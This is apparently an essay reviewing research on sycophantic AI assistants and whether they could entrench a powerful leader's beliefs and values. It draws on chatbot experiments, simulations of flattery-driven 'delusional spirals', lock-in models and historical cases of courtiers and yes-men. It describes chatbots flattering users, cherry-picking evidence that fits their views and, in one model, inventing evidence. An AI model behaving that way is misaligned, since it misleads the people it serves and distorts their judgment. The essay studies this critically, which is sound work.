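Cheng and colleagues then tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans told a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it over eight exchanges. The researchers used a hidden instruction to make the chatbot treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Afterwards participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

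People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt about one point more in the right (roughly 5.2 compared with 4.2) and were about half a point less willing to make amends. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger there, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

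Agreement weakened people's second thoughts but did not end them. Half of the flattered participants still apologised, and in the live chats their willingness to make amends stayed above the scale's midpoint.

It's also unclear how much of the difference came from flattery. Because one chatbot approved and the other condemned, flattery may have made people surer of themselves, or criticism may have made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. Either way, people who met disagreement reconsidered more often, which supports the premise that friction prompts reconsideration. The prime minister could also mistake neutrality for approval. Her assistant gives her the justice minister's objections in four measured lines, and she may take its calm tone as a sign that it agrees with her.

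In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted it less and thought its advice was worse, but the advice changed their judgment just as much. Participants also rated agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments these replies made them about 13% more inclined to come back for more advice.

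One possible explanation is that the agreeing chatbot rarely brought up the other person's point of view. According to the preprint, fewer than 10% of its replies encouraged participants to consider it, while the critical chatbot did so much more often. Even if everything a user believes after such a conversation is true, she may have thought only about herself. The prime minister's assistant has a similar effect when it files the father's letter under "policing complaints".

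These ratings, like those in the Hong Kong experiment, are judgments of particular cases, which can change while a person's values stay the same. The conflicts were also fairly minor, and participants gave their ratings minutes after the conversation.

### Evidence chosen to fit

An assistant can agree with someone without praising her, by choosing evidence that fits what she already thinks. Such selection can mislead even a careful reader.

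Suppose the prime minister suspects that long notice periods keep marches peaceful, but gives the idea even odds. Her assistant sends her five police reports that support it. Each report is twice as likely to turn up if notice periods work as if they don't, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, she should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence. Her odds go from 1:1 to 2⁵:1, or 32:1, and she is now 97% sure.

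This would be right if the assistant had sent her the first five reports it found. But suppose it had thirty and picked five that fitted her suspicion. Say a report is favourable two thirds of the time if notice periods work and one third of the time if they don't. Even if notice periods are useless, thirty reports will include at least five favourable ones about 99% of the time. She was almost certain to receive five favourable reports either way, so together they have a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and she should have stayed at roughly even odds. All five reports are genuine and her arithmetic is correct, but she went from even odds to 32 to 1 because she mistook a selection for a fair sample.

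In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a more general result about ideal reasoners who tell a chatbot their best guess and get back examples it generated from that guess. However long the conversations last, the group's beliefs stay the same on average, but each member grows surer of her own guess. Nobody in this model wants her guess to be right or avoids bad news, so open-mindedness alone would not prevent this.

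To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind it. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and between rounds the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, gave them a new sequence. The rule was only that all three numbers had to be even. Someone who guessed "even numbers that go up by two" could therefore see 8, 10, 12 and feel confirmed. The results depended on how the chatbot chose its sequences:

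| Chatbot's way of choosing sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants given random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot, rather than a flattering one (29.5% versus 5.9%). A fifth chatbot was instructed to praise participants' thinking but not told which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Praise itself may therefore matter less than the choice of examples.

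The gap between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant, although the two groups differed clearly in confidence. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating. The puzzle took about five minutes, and nobody's career or self-respect depended on the answer. A prime minister has defended her views on public order for years, so a surprising report might shake her much less than a surprising sequence shook these participants. She also has critics who bring her evidence that her assistant didn't choose.

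### Spirals in ideal reasoners

In a long conversation, an assistant's replies affect what the user says next, which in turn affects the assistant's later replies. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In their model, a user starts out 50% sure that a claim is true. Each round, she says whether she thinks it is true or false, and the surer she is of one answer, the more likely she is to give it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time.

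With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each value of π, Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

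The user almost never became certain of a false answer when the chatbot was impartial, but she did half the time when it always flattered her, because she ended up sure of whichever answer she had voiced first. Even a chatbot that flattered in only a tenth of its replies produced significantly more false certainty than the impartial one. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that put the share of flattering replies at 50–70% for leading models, though this rate, like other measures of sycophancy, may be lower for current models.

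Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty rarer but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to share. In the model, when the user voices the wrong answer, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so an agreeable chatbot can give her such a piece that often. An impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time.

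We calculate from these settings that, in a conversation with no time limit, a user whose chatbot always flatters but never lies has about a 15% chance of becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer, compared with less than 1% if the chatbot is impartial. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the wrong answer, each further exchange with the flattering chatbot tends to make her surer.

The prime minister came into office with views already formed. If the user starts out 77% sure of the wrong answer, her chance of becoming 99% sure of it rises to about 57% with the truthful flatterer, compared with only 3% with the impartial chatbot. For someone who already has convictions, a spiral therefore looks much like freezing, because she keeps her original view and becomes harder to persuade. The same flattery would also make her surer of a correct view.

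Warning people about flattery only partly protects them. In another version of the model, the user knows that the chatbot may flatter her and tries to estimate how much it does so as they talk. She falls into false certainty less often, but it still happens. Chandra and colleagues compare her to the judge in a well-known economic model, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's exact strategy.

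Something similar has happened to real users. Eugene Torres, an accountant, started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. He and another user, Allan Brooks, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. An organisation called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so extreme spirals are either rare or seldom reported.

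The model assumes there is a correct answer that the evidence points to. It therefore fits the beliefs behind the prime minister's ranking of order above protest, such as how often marches turn violent, better than it fits the ranking itself.

### When the assistant learns from its users

An assistant can also repeat people's own opinions back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of people who each estimate some quantity from their own observations and an assistant's advice. The assistant bases its advice on what the same people have told it. They don't realise this, so they treat the advice as independent evidence and count their own opinions twice. The assistant then learns from their new, more confident opinions.

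Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much everybody trusts everybody else. If N − 1 people use the assistant, it gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives its advice a weight of λ₂, the group becomes permanently stuck on a wrong estimate when:

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to get the group stuck on a false belief, so people could trust the assistant only a little over a tenth as much as themselves and still all end up wrong.

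For a prime minister with a private assistant, N − 1 is 1. She gets stuck only if λ₁ and λ₂ multiply to more than 1, which requires at least one of them to give the other's opinions more weight than its own. That condition is hard for two equals to meet, but an assistant built to learn her preferences might well give her opinions a weight of 1.5. She would then get stuck if she gave its advice a weight of just 0.7. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the weights never change, whereas a bad enough failure could make her trust the assistant less.

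Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit on topics such as falling populations. It also played an authority that summarised their opinions and reported the summary back. On all four topics, opinions converged close to one end of the scale. On one topic, the group started out split into two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone held the same extreme view.

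In that simulation the same model played every part, and its instructions specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority. Real people argue with their families and sometimes dislike being told what everyone else thinks. The simulated people also changed their opinions a lot before those opinions stopped changing, so the loop doesn't preserve the views people start with.

### Signs in everyday use

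Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. If the models were learning people's ideas and repeating them back to users, variety should fall faster after each switch to a newer version trained on more recent human data.

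That happened at all three switches they could test. The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also looked at the most active 1% of users, adjusting for who they were and how they used the site. All six measures of variety showed a downward change after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant.

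Other explanations are possible. People may have used a new version for different tasks or moved certain tasks from one model to the other, or something unrelated may have changed around the same dates. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and ask for randomised trials. Even a proven fall in the variety of what people typed would not show that their values had become less varied. For example, a user might stop asking about religion because she has found a priest to talk to.

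Among 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand, and other severe problems were rarer. Problems were more common when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health. At a rate of one in a thousand, somebody who had 20 conversations a day would have about seven conversations a year with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

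Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what users went on to believe or do. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect a change in who gave ratings. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, much as participants in the quarrel experiments preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

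The low rate of severe cases is good news about delusions, but it is little evidence about whether people's values freeze, because almost all of the prime minister's conversations over the ten years would look sensible individually.

### People who notice

Many users notice flattery and try to counter it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that 54,014 people wrote on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately bad business ideas. Others pretended to be someone else, asked a rival model the same question, or repeated the question in a different tone to see whether the answer changed.

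When people noticed the chatbot flattering them, they told it to challenge their reasoning or asked it what they were overlooking. One user had learned to ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning a suspected allergy, so the chatbot had no user opinion to agree with. Some switched to another company's model, and others stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

This is evidence against the idea that people passively accept an assistant's agreement. These users looked for what the argument for freezing calls friction, even though they were comfortable enough without it. But Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for words related to flattery, so the sample leaves out people who never noticed any. We also can't tell from it whether the countermeasures worked. About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about flattery or similar behaviour, slightly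 more than the share that expressed serious concern. Some people wrote that a chatbot's constant approval had helped them through trauma or loneliness.

The countermeasures also work better against praise than against content selected to suit the reader. One user had learned to skip the compliments, but doing so does nothing about the selection. Asking a neutral question is a better defence, although it offers less protection when the assistant already knows the user's views, as it would after writing the prime minister's speeches for ten years.

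She knows a lot about policing, so she could still test the assistant by giving it a bad bill and seeing whether it objects. Testing how it treats her values would be harder, because she'd first have to suspect that something was wrong with them.

### From certainty to values

The experiments give fairly good evidence that agreement leaves people surer of themselves and less inclined to make amends than criticism does. They also give good evidence that showing people examples chosen to fit their guess makes them more confident but no closer to the truth. Both effects appeared within minutes, in people with no particular power. None of these studies followed anyone's values for years, so none shows passive value freezing.

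These results don't show that an agreeable assistant would stop a prime minister's values from changing, partly because the effects may not last. Most of the opinion change in the persuasion experiments faded within months, and the extra certainty that comes from agreement may fade too. But unlike a participant in an experiment, a prime minister would keep talking to her assistant, which could renew that certainty.

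The other gap is between beliefs and values. It's plausible that people seldom revise a value while the facts seem to support it. If the prime minister never learns that most marches are peaceful, she has less reason to ask why she ranks order so high. An assistant could then keep her values from changing by protecting her existing beliefs. But she could also learn every relevant fact and still rank order first, or come to care about protest because her daughter joins a march. The evidence doesn't show how often either happens.

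Deep values may also change so rarely in adults that an agreeable assistant has little change to prevent. Finding out would require a long study, of the kind that could also show whether people's values are frozen or still changing.

Newly elected local councillors would be good subjects because they take office on the same day and soon have to choose between competing values. Researchers could randomly assign them to three groups and follow them for a four-year term. The first group would get an ordinary commercial assistant with memory. The second would get the same assistant, instructed to choose material without regard to the councillor's own views. The third would get extra hours from human staff instead. Giving officeholders a deliberately flattering assistant for four years would be hard to justify, and the ordinary one is a more useful test.

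Every six months, the councillors would answer questions about their values and report the objections that had reached them. If the argument that agreeable assistants freeze values is right, those with the ordinary assistant should hear fewer objections, grow surer of themselves, and revise their priorities less often than the other groups. If they hear as many objections, the assistant isn't removing friction. If they hear fewer but revise their priorities as often as the other groups, friction matters less than the argument requires.

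The study would have to be large. Suppose 30% of councillors would normally revise an important priority during a term, and the ordinary assistant cuts this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 290 councillors in each group. If revisions are rarer, say 6% compared with 4%, they would need almost 1,900 per group.

In the final year, half of the councillors with the ordinary assistant could switch to the version that ignores their views. If they then revised their priorities more often than those who kept the ordinary one, that would suggest the ordinary assistant had been keeping them from reconsidering. If they didn't, they may have been content with their values all along, or they may have been slow to regain the habit of reconsidering them.

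## Are powerful people more exposed than others?

A prime minister could be more exposed to flattery than the ordinary people in most experiments. The people around her have reasons to tell her what she wants to hear, and power may make her less willing to listen to anyone who doesn't. An AI assistant would take over work that courtiers, officials and advisers have done, so we can study their record to understand what it might change.

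### Flattery at court

Machiavelli wrote in *The Prince* that rulers can hardly avoid flattery. Courts are full of flatterers because people enjoy their own affairs so much that they deceive themselves about them. He thought a prince could discourage flattery only by letting people know that the truth won't offend him, but that once everybody may tell him the truth, they stop respecting him.

Machiavelli's solution was for the prince to choose a few wise advisers and let only them speak freely, and only about matters he raises. This protects the prince's standing, but he may never hear about anything he doesn't think to ask. The prime minister would ask such advisers how much notice a march should need, but not about the father's letter, because she doesn't know it exists. Machiavelli concluded that a prince without good judgment can't get good advice, because each adviser will pursue his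 own interests and the prince won't recognize it.

In *The Court Society*, the sociologist Norbert Elias described how Louis XIV of France controlled his nobles by controlling who could get near him. Even his getting out of bed was a ceremony, in which groups of nobles entered the bedroom in a fixed order and helping him with his shirt was a prized honour. Louis could raise or ruin a courtier's standing by granting or withholding such favours, so courtiers watched his moods closely. Anyone who brought him unwelcome news risked losing a position that might have taken years to win.

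Rivalry at court also helped the king. In Elias's account, Louis kept the groups around him divided so that none could challenge him. A courtier whose rival had blundered would have had good reason to tell the king. A ruler who had one AI assistant and no courtiers would avoid flattery from people competing for her favour, but she would also no longer hear what they said about each other.

### The meat that Ryazan never produced

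In January 1959, Aleksei Larionov, who ran the Ryazan region southeast of Moscow for the Communist Party, promised that it would produce 150,000 tons of meat that year. It had delivered 48,400 tons the year before. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) describes how the promise came about. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted his country to catch up with the United States in meat production. A regional party conference had just pledged 75,000 tons, and Larionov phoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later, an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to double the figure. Khrushchev visited in February and said how pleased he was.

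By October, the region didn't have enough cattle left to keep the promise. Larionov set up a commission that took livestock from farms and private citizens and phoned district leaders at night to demand more. At a meeting that month, he asked the district leaders one by one, in front of their colleagues, whether they would fulfil the plan. The two he had won over beforehand said yes, and so did everyone else. One district leader recalled that nobody asked them how they would do it.

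On 16 December, the region announced that it had reached 150,000 tons. Investigators later found that it had really produced about 60,000. Most of the rest came from three kinds of deception:

| What officials counted as new meat from Ryazan | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat and cattle they had bought elsewhere, even in Moscow shops | 39,500 |
| Cattle they had weighed but left on the farms to fatten, including some they counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
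| Meat they had sold back to farms and delivered again, with fake receipts | 16,800 |

These and the 60,000 tons of real production add up to 147,500 tons. The purchases were legal, and the rules allowed a limited amount of the second practice. The fake receipts were plain fraud and needed the help of farms, shops and accountants.

People did try to warn Moscow. In April 1960 a procurement official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev that papers had gone back and forth for a few days until every farm had fulfilled its plan, and asked where the meat was. His district leader, F. S. Ponomarev, called a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate. Ponomarev also collected more than 60 signatures from local dignitaries denying Evtiukhin's claim, and Evtiukhin backed down. After a warning about a different district, some 60 people signed a similar denial.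 Averkii Aristov, a senior official in Moscow, later asked how he could have disbelieved so many comrades.

The fraud left the region's collective farms with almost 350 million rubles of debt. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, on the eve of his dismissal. Even then, the leadership put out an account that protected Khrushchev, saying that Ryazan had at least produced 102,000 tons. At least one member of the Presidium, the party's top leadership, knew this was false.

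Fear explains part of this, as Herd would expect. One letter writer said that objecting would have meant losing one's job and party membership. But Gorlizki argues that fear alone can't explain why hundreds of people took such risks. He compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar farming region whose leader also bullied his subordinates and wanted to lead the country in meat. Officials there had weaker personal ties, and they cheated much less. In Ryazan, the worst districts for fake receipts were run by five men whom Larionov had promoted and protected for years. He boasted that he hadn't reprimanded a single party official in five years. People also deceive their leaders out of loyalty, so removing fear would remove only some of their reasons for doing it.

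The Ryazan case was unusually large, but Mark Harrison, who has studied Soviet accounting fraud, finds that false figures were apparently widespread in some industries and periods. He also finds that the cases commonly involved conspiracy.

The affair also concerned the kind of facts that eventually become known. Khrushchev learned the truth within about a year because the cattle ran out, and government policy then changed sharply. If the prime minister is wrong to rank order above protest, no comparable shortage will reveal the mistake.

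### Why honest subordinates learn to agree

Subordinates can end up agreeing with a boss even when the boss wants their honest opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) derives this from the difficulty of judging employees' work. A firm wants its employees to work hard at finding things out, but often it can judge their findings only by their supervisor's opinion. Employees paid on that basis earn more if their findings match what the supervisor already thinks.

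This example uses invented numbers and is based on the explanation of the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A prime minister wants to know how many police officers a large march needs. A civil servant studies past marches and estimates 200, with a typical error of 50. The prime minister has a hunch, with a typical error of 100. Nobody will ever learn the right number, so she pays him according to how close his answer is to her hunch. If he has no idea what her hunch is, his best answer is 200, because his evidence about the truth is also his best evidence about what she thinks.

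Now suppose he hears that she is thinking of 350. The rumour is correct, but he knows that such rumours have a typical error of 50. To get as close to her hunch as he can, he should answer 325, which is five sixths of the way from 200 to 350.

If he had answered honestly, she should have given his study four fifths of the weight and her hunch one fifth, and settled on 230. If she weights his answer of 325 the same way, she settles on 330 and thinks his study has nearly confirmed her hunch. Knowing what he is doing helps her very little. She could try to work back from 325 to his evidence, but she doesn't know exactly what he heard, so her result would have a typical error of about 255, and she would do better to rely on her hunch.

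The better the civil servant knows her mind, the less his own evidence affects his answer. If the rumours had a typical error of only 10, he would answer 349. An assistant that has written her speeches for ten years can predict her views with about that accuracy. It would have the same incentive as the civil servant if its training rewarded her approval.

In Prendergast's model, a firm may do best to give up performance pay so that its employees stay honest. *Why Yes Men* raises a good objection to applying the model to real offices. A boss who wanted honest estimates would hide her own until the last moment, but bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their opinions very clear. The post suggests that these bosses want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. A prime minister who wanted honest estimates could in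 principle hide her opinions from a civil servant, but she could hardly hide them from an AI assistant that drafts her letters.

Subordinates sometimes have a reason to disagree, too. In Kim and Ryu's model in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a subordinate may defy instructions to seem capable when the boss can't tell how good the subordinate's information is. One reader of the blog post had seen this at work, where engineers liked to show that they were cleverer than management. An assistant lacks this motive because it has no reputation for brilliance to build.

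The problem may also be worse in government than in business. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that a firm run by yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, whereas governments face little or no such correction. Elections can correct governments, but they come years apart and voters judge many things at once.

### When the ruler can punish

Dictators have a harsher version of the problem, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from what they tell him.

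Suppose 60% of a dictator's officials support him and always praise him. If only 20% of the others praise him too, there is an 88% chance that an official who praises him is a supporter. If fear makes 95% of the others praise him, that chance falls to 61%. This is barely above the 60% he started with, so he learns almost nothing from the praise. These numbers are invented, but they show why a ruler can't use fear to find out what people think.

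A dictator may also avoid the advisers who would serve him best. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, argue that a capable adviser is more dangerous because he can tell which plots would succeed. Suppose half of all plots would succeed, and an adviser joins a plot only if he is at least 80% sure it will. A poor judge of plots gives each one a 50% chance, so he stays loyal. An adviser who judges nine plots out of ten correctly can be 90% sure of one that looks promising, so he joins about half of them. Weak dictators in particular therefore prefer mediocre but loyal advisers.

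A capable assistant that never plots would spare rulers this choice. A dictator who had to settle for mediocre advice could get excellent advice, as Herd hopes. But he would also need capable people less, and they were often the ones with enough standing to contradict him.

### Chief executives and their admirers

The most direct evidence about powerful people comes from American chief executives. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) uses a 2001 survey of chief executives and the directors and top managers they dealt with. The main analysis covers 451 chief executives, and 3,135 directors and managers also replied. On average, each director or manager had exaggerated their praise of the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.6 times in the previous year, and had expressed more agreement than they felt 3.3 times.

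Among chief executives, those with higher social status, such as seats on several boards or degrees from elite universities, received more flattery, especially from people of lower status.

Park and colleagues found that chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident. They measured overconfidence by comparing how the executives rated their own strategic judgment and leadership with how others rated them. When their companies did badly, overconfident executives changed strategy less over the next two years. The correlations were modest, at 0.24 between flattery and overconfidence and −0.29 between flattery and later change in strategy.

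Flattered chief executives heard from colleagues about poor results and new competitors about as often as other chief executives did. This is the most troubling result for Herd's side. Park and colleagues think the flattered executives blamed bad results on the economy, or on subordinates who had carried out the strategy badly. If so, an assistant that gave the prime minister every unwelcome fact but also praised her judgment might leave her as stubborn as before.

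At struggling companies, an increase in flattery from the average to one standard deviation above it made a chief executive's eventual dismissal 64% more likely. This partly supports Block, since these companies did suffer in the market. But the correction came from removing the leader, who had not changed course, so a ruler whom nobody can remove would carry on as before.

The study is correlational, so something Park and colleagues didn't measure could explain both the flattery and the stubbornness. They did control for several factors, including the chief executive's narcissism and flattery and overconfidence in earlier years. Repeating the study would require hundreds of chief executives to answer private questions about themselves, so such strong evidence is likely to stay rare.

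In this study, strategy means things like spending on advertising and research and the range of businesses a company is in. A chief executive could keep these the same while coming to care much more about her employees. And a love of praise does not always make leaders rigid. Park and colleagues discuss earlier research by Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick, who found that more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more, perhaps because dramatic moves attract attention.

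### Power and advice

Power may also make people worse listeners, whatever their advisers do. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports four studies. In one, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. In others, people made a judgment and then received advice about it. People with more power took less advice, largely because they were more confident. In the fourth study, their final judgments were also less accurate.

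Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) found much the same in the four experiments of *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*. People who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as heavily as advice from novices. Confidence and a feeling of competing with the adviser both contributed. When the researchers led powerful participants to feel they were cooperating with their advisers, the participants gave more weight to experts than to novices.

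The two teams' very similar results are reassuring, but Harvard has since concluded that Francesca Gino, who worked on the experiments by Tost and colleagues, committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies it. The work by See and colleagues doesn't involve her, so it is the safer support for the basic claim. The finding about competition and cooperation rests on the Tost experiments, so other researchers need to repeat them.

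*When Power Makes Others Speechless*, by the same three researchers, found that when leaders felt powerful, they talked more, their teams communicated less, and the teams then performed worse. This happened only if the leader held a formal position, because it depended on the others going along with the leader.

Most of these studies either made people feel powerful for a short time or compared ordinary employees. A prime minister who has been in office for ten years might be much more confident than the people studied, or she might have learned from experience to consult others. The studies also mostly concern judgments with a right answer, so they provide little evidence about whether she would reconsider her view of the value of marches.

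### An assistant in the courtier's place

An assistant has no career or faction, so it lacks the motives that corrupted advice in Ryazan and at Versailles. It also makes Machiavelli's dilemma much easier. Even a discreet minister would remember having corrected the prime minister, but she can tell an assistant to be blunt and learn in private that her bill is bad, without anyone respecting her less for it.

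She might also take the assistant's advice more seriously than her justice minister's. Powerful people may discount advice partly because they feel they are competing with the adviser, and an assistant isn't competing with her for her job or for credit. But she would then take its compliments as seriously as its criticism, along with any slant in its answers.

It is hard to say how much an assistant's praise would influence powerful people. In the study of chief executives, flattering press coverage had no separate effect on strategy once Park et al. controlled for flattery from colleagues. They suggest that chief executives respect their peers' opinions more than journalists'. Executives could treat an assistant's opinion like a journalist's at first, and like a peer's once the assistant had been right often enough.

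An AI assistant would also have many more opportunities to flatter. Park and colleagues contacted about 13 people for each chief executive who replied. If each of those people gave 3.6 exaggerated compliments about strategy a year, the chief executive would hear roughly one a week. Anthropic found that Claude flattered people in 9% of conversations where they asked for personal guidance. At that rate, a prime minister who had ten conversations a day with an assistant would be flattered in about 330 of them a year. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to matter even if each compliment from a machine has less effect.

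Leaders who do favours for flatterers risk looking naive to others, according to a series of studies with 4,612 participants in *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023). That risk gives leaders a reason to keep human flatterers at a distance. They don't have the same reason to resist flattery from a private assistant, because no one else sees those exchanges.

Honesty towards the ruler would also not be enough to prevent another Ryazan. An assistant working for Khrushchev would have read the false receipts. It might have noticed that 26,300 tons of meat appeared in the first ten days of October 1959, more than half of what the region had delivered in the whole previous year. But regional officials would have had assistants too, and one that simply did what Ponomarev wanted could have drafted his denials and made each sound different. Many of today's assistants would probably refuse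 to help with open fraud, but most misleading reports are milder than that, and helping an official present his results well is ordinary office work.

A bigger difference from the courtier is that one assistant can replace all the advisers. Suppose a ruler has five advisers, and each has a 20% chance of raising a particular objection. If they decide independently, she hears it from at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If she replaced them with an assistant three times as likely as any one of them to raise it, she would hear it only 60% of the time.

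These numbers are invented, and they favor the advisers by assuming that each one decides independently whether to speak up. Officials who fear the same ruler tend to keep quiet together, as they did when Larionov went round the room. If the five advisers always spoke up or stayed silent together, the ruler would hear the objection only 20% of the time and would be much better off with the assistant. So replacing advisers with an assistant would probably help a dictator whose ministers are all terrified of him, but hurt a prime minister whose cabinet still argues. The assistant would do the least harm if it joined the five advisers instead of replacing them.

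An assistant also never resigns. When the justice minister resigns over the policing bill, the prime minister and voters learn how strongly she objected, because people don't give up their careers over small disagreements. An assistant can write that it strongly objects, but it gives up nothing by doing so, and the prime minister can reword her question until the objection disappears. Ministers also threaten to resign for selfish reasons, so she would sometimes be right to ignore them. Still, nothing an assistant writes can be as convincing as a resignation.

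AI assistants may narrow one difference between rulers and everyone else. If AI flattery doesn't depend on the user's rank, as Du and colleagues argue, then a retired teacher now has something like a courtier. But he also has a wife who tells him when he is being unreasonable, and if he ignores good advice about his savings, he loses his own money. A prime minister's staff are more careful about contradicting her, and her mistakes mostly harm other people. Even if the assistant flatters them equally, she is at greater risk because she has less to correct the flattery.

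### What leaders say they do

Some leaders already consult AI assistants. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI quite often. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes him as wanting a "second opinion" and asking questions such as what others had done and whether "we should think the complete opposite". According to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and his colleagues also used AI in their daily work. People criticised him for this, and his spokesman replied that no sensitive information went into these tools and that they were used for more general questions.

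Kristersson's account is mildly encouraging. Someone who asks whether he should do the opposite wants to be challenged, and asking for a second opinion implies that he already has one from somebody else. He was also using general products that didn't have his government's confidential papers, which is very different from using an assistant that reads all his mail. But this is a politician's own description of his habits, and it doesn't show how often he asked such questions or whether an answer ever changed his mind.

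Together with signs that British members of parliament use AI to help write speeches, this evidence shows that politicians use assistants for real work, but not that flattery has affected any of their decisions. Chief executives' public praise for AI is even weaker evidence, because many of them sell it or have invested heavily in it.

A policy's resemblance to something a chatbot would write is poor evidence that a flattering chatbot led to it, though people sometimes make that claim, usually on this basis. A junior official may have drafted the text with a chatbot after the leader had decided, or the chatbot may have repeated an idea that was already common. To support the claim, we would need the conversation or a witness to it, and some record of what the leader intended beforehand. If she had already planned the same policy, the assistant may still have made her surer of it, but only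 someone who knew what doubts she had could tell.

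## When does a pause in moral change become permanent?

Suppose an assistant keeps a ruler from reconsidering anything important, and her values don't change for twenty years. Other rulers have held power for much longer. Sobhuza II of Swaziland had reigned for almost 61 years when he died in 1982, and Francisco Franco had ruled Spain for 36 when he died in 1975. Even if neither man had changed his mind about anything while in power, his death gave people with other values a chance to gain power.

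A pause in moral change becomes value lock-in when nothing is likely to end it any more, however long it has lasted. Lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, requires that powerful people have become very unlikely to adopt values from outside a small set. A seventy-year-old ruler whose heir disagrees with her doesn't meet that condition, however stubborn she is. The condition might be met within a year if a ruler will never age, can't be overthrown and has lost her curiosity. MacAskill accepts in his Forethought essay that no sharp line separates lock-in from other events with very lasting effects. Herd's "loose lock-in" is only a pause, since he expects boredom or curiosity to end it.

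### How such pauses have ended

In the past, a ruler's fixed ideas lost their influence when she died, handed power to a successor, lost a war, was overthrown in a rebellion, or ruined the economy. Only economic failure regularly gives the ruler herself a reason to reconsider, as when Khrushchev changed course after the cattle ran out. The other events mostly replace her. The Khmer Rouge had not reconsidered its policies in Cambodia when Vietnam's army drove it from power in 1979.

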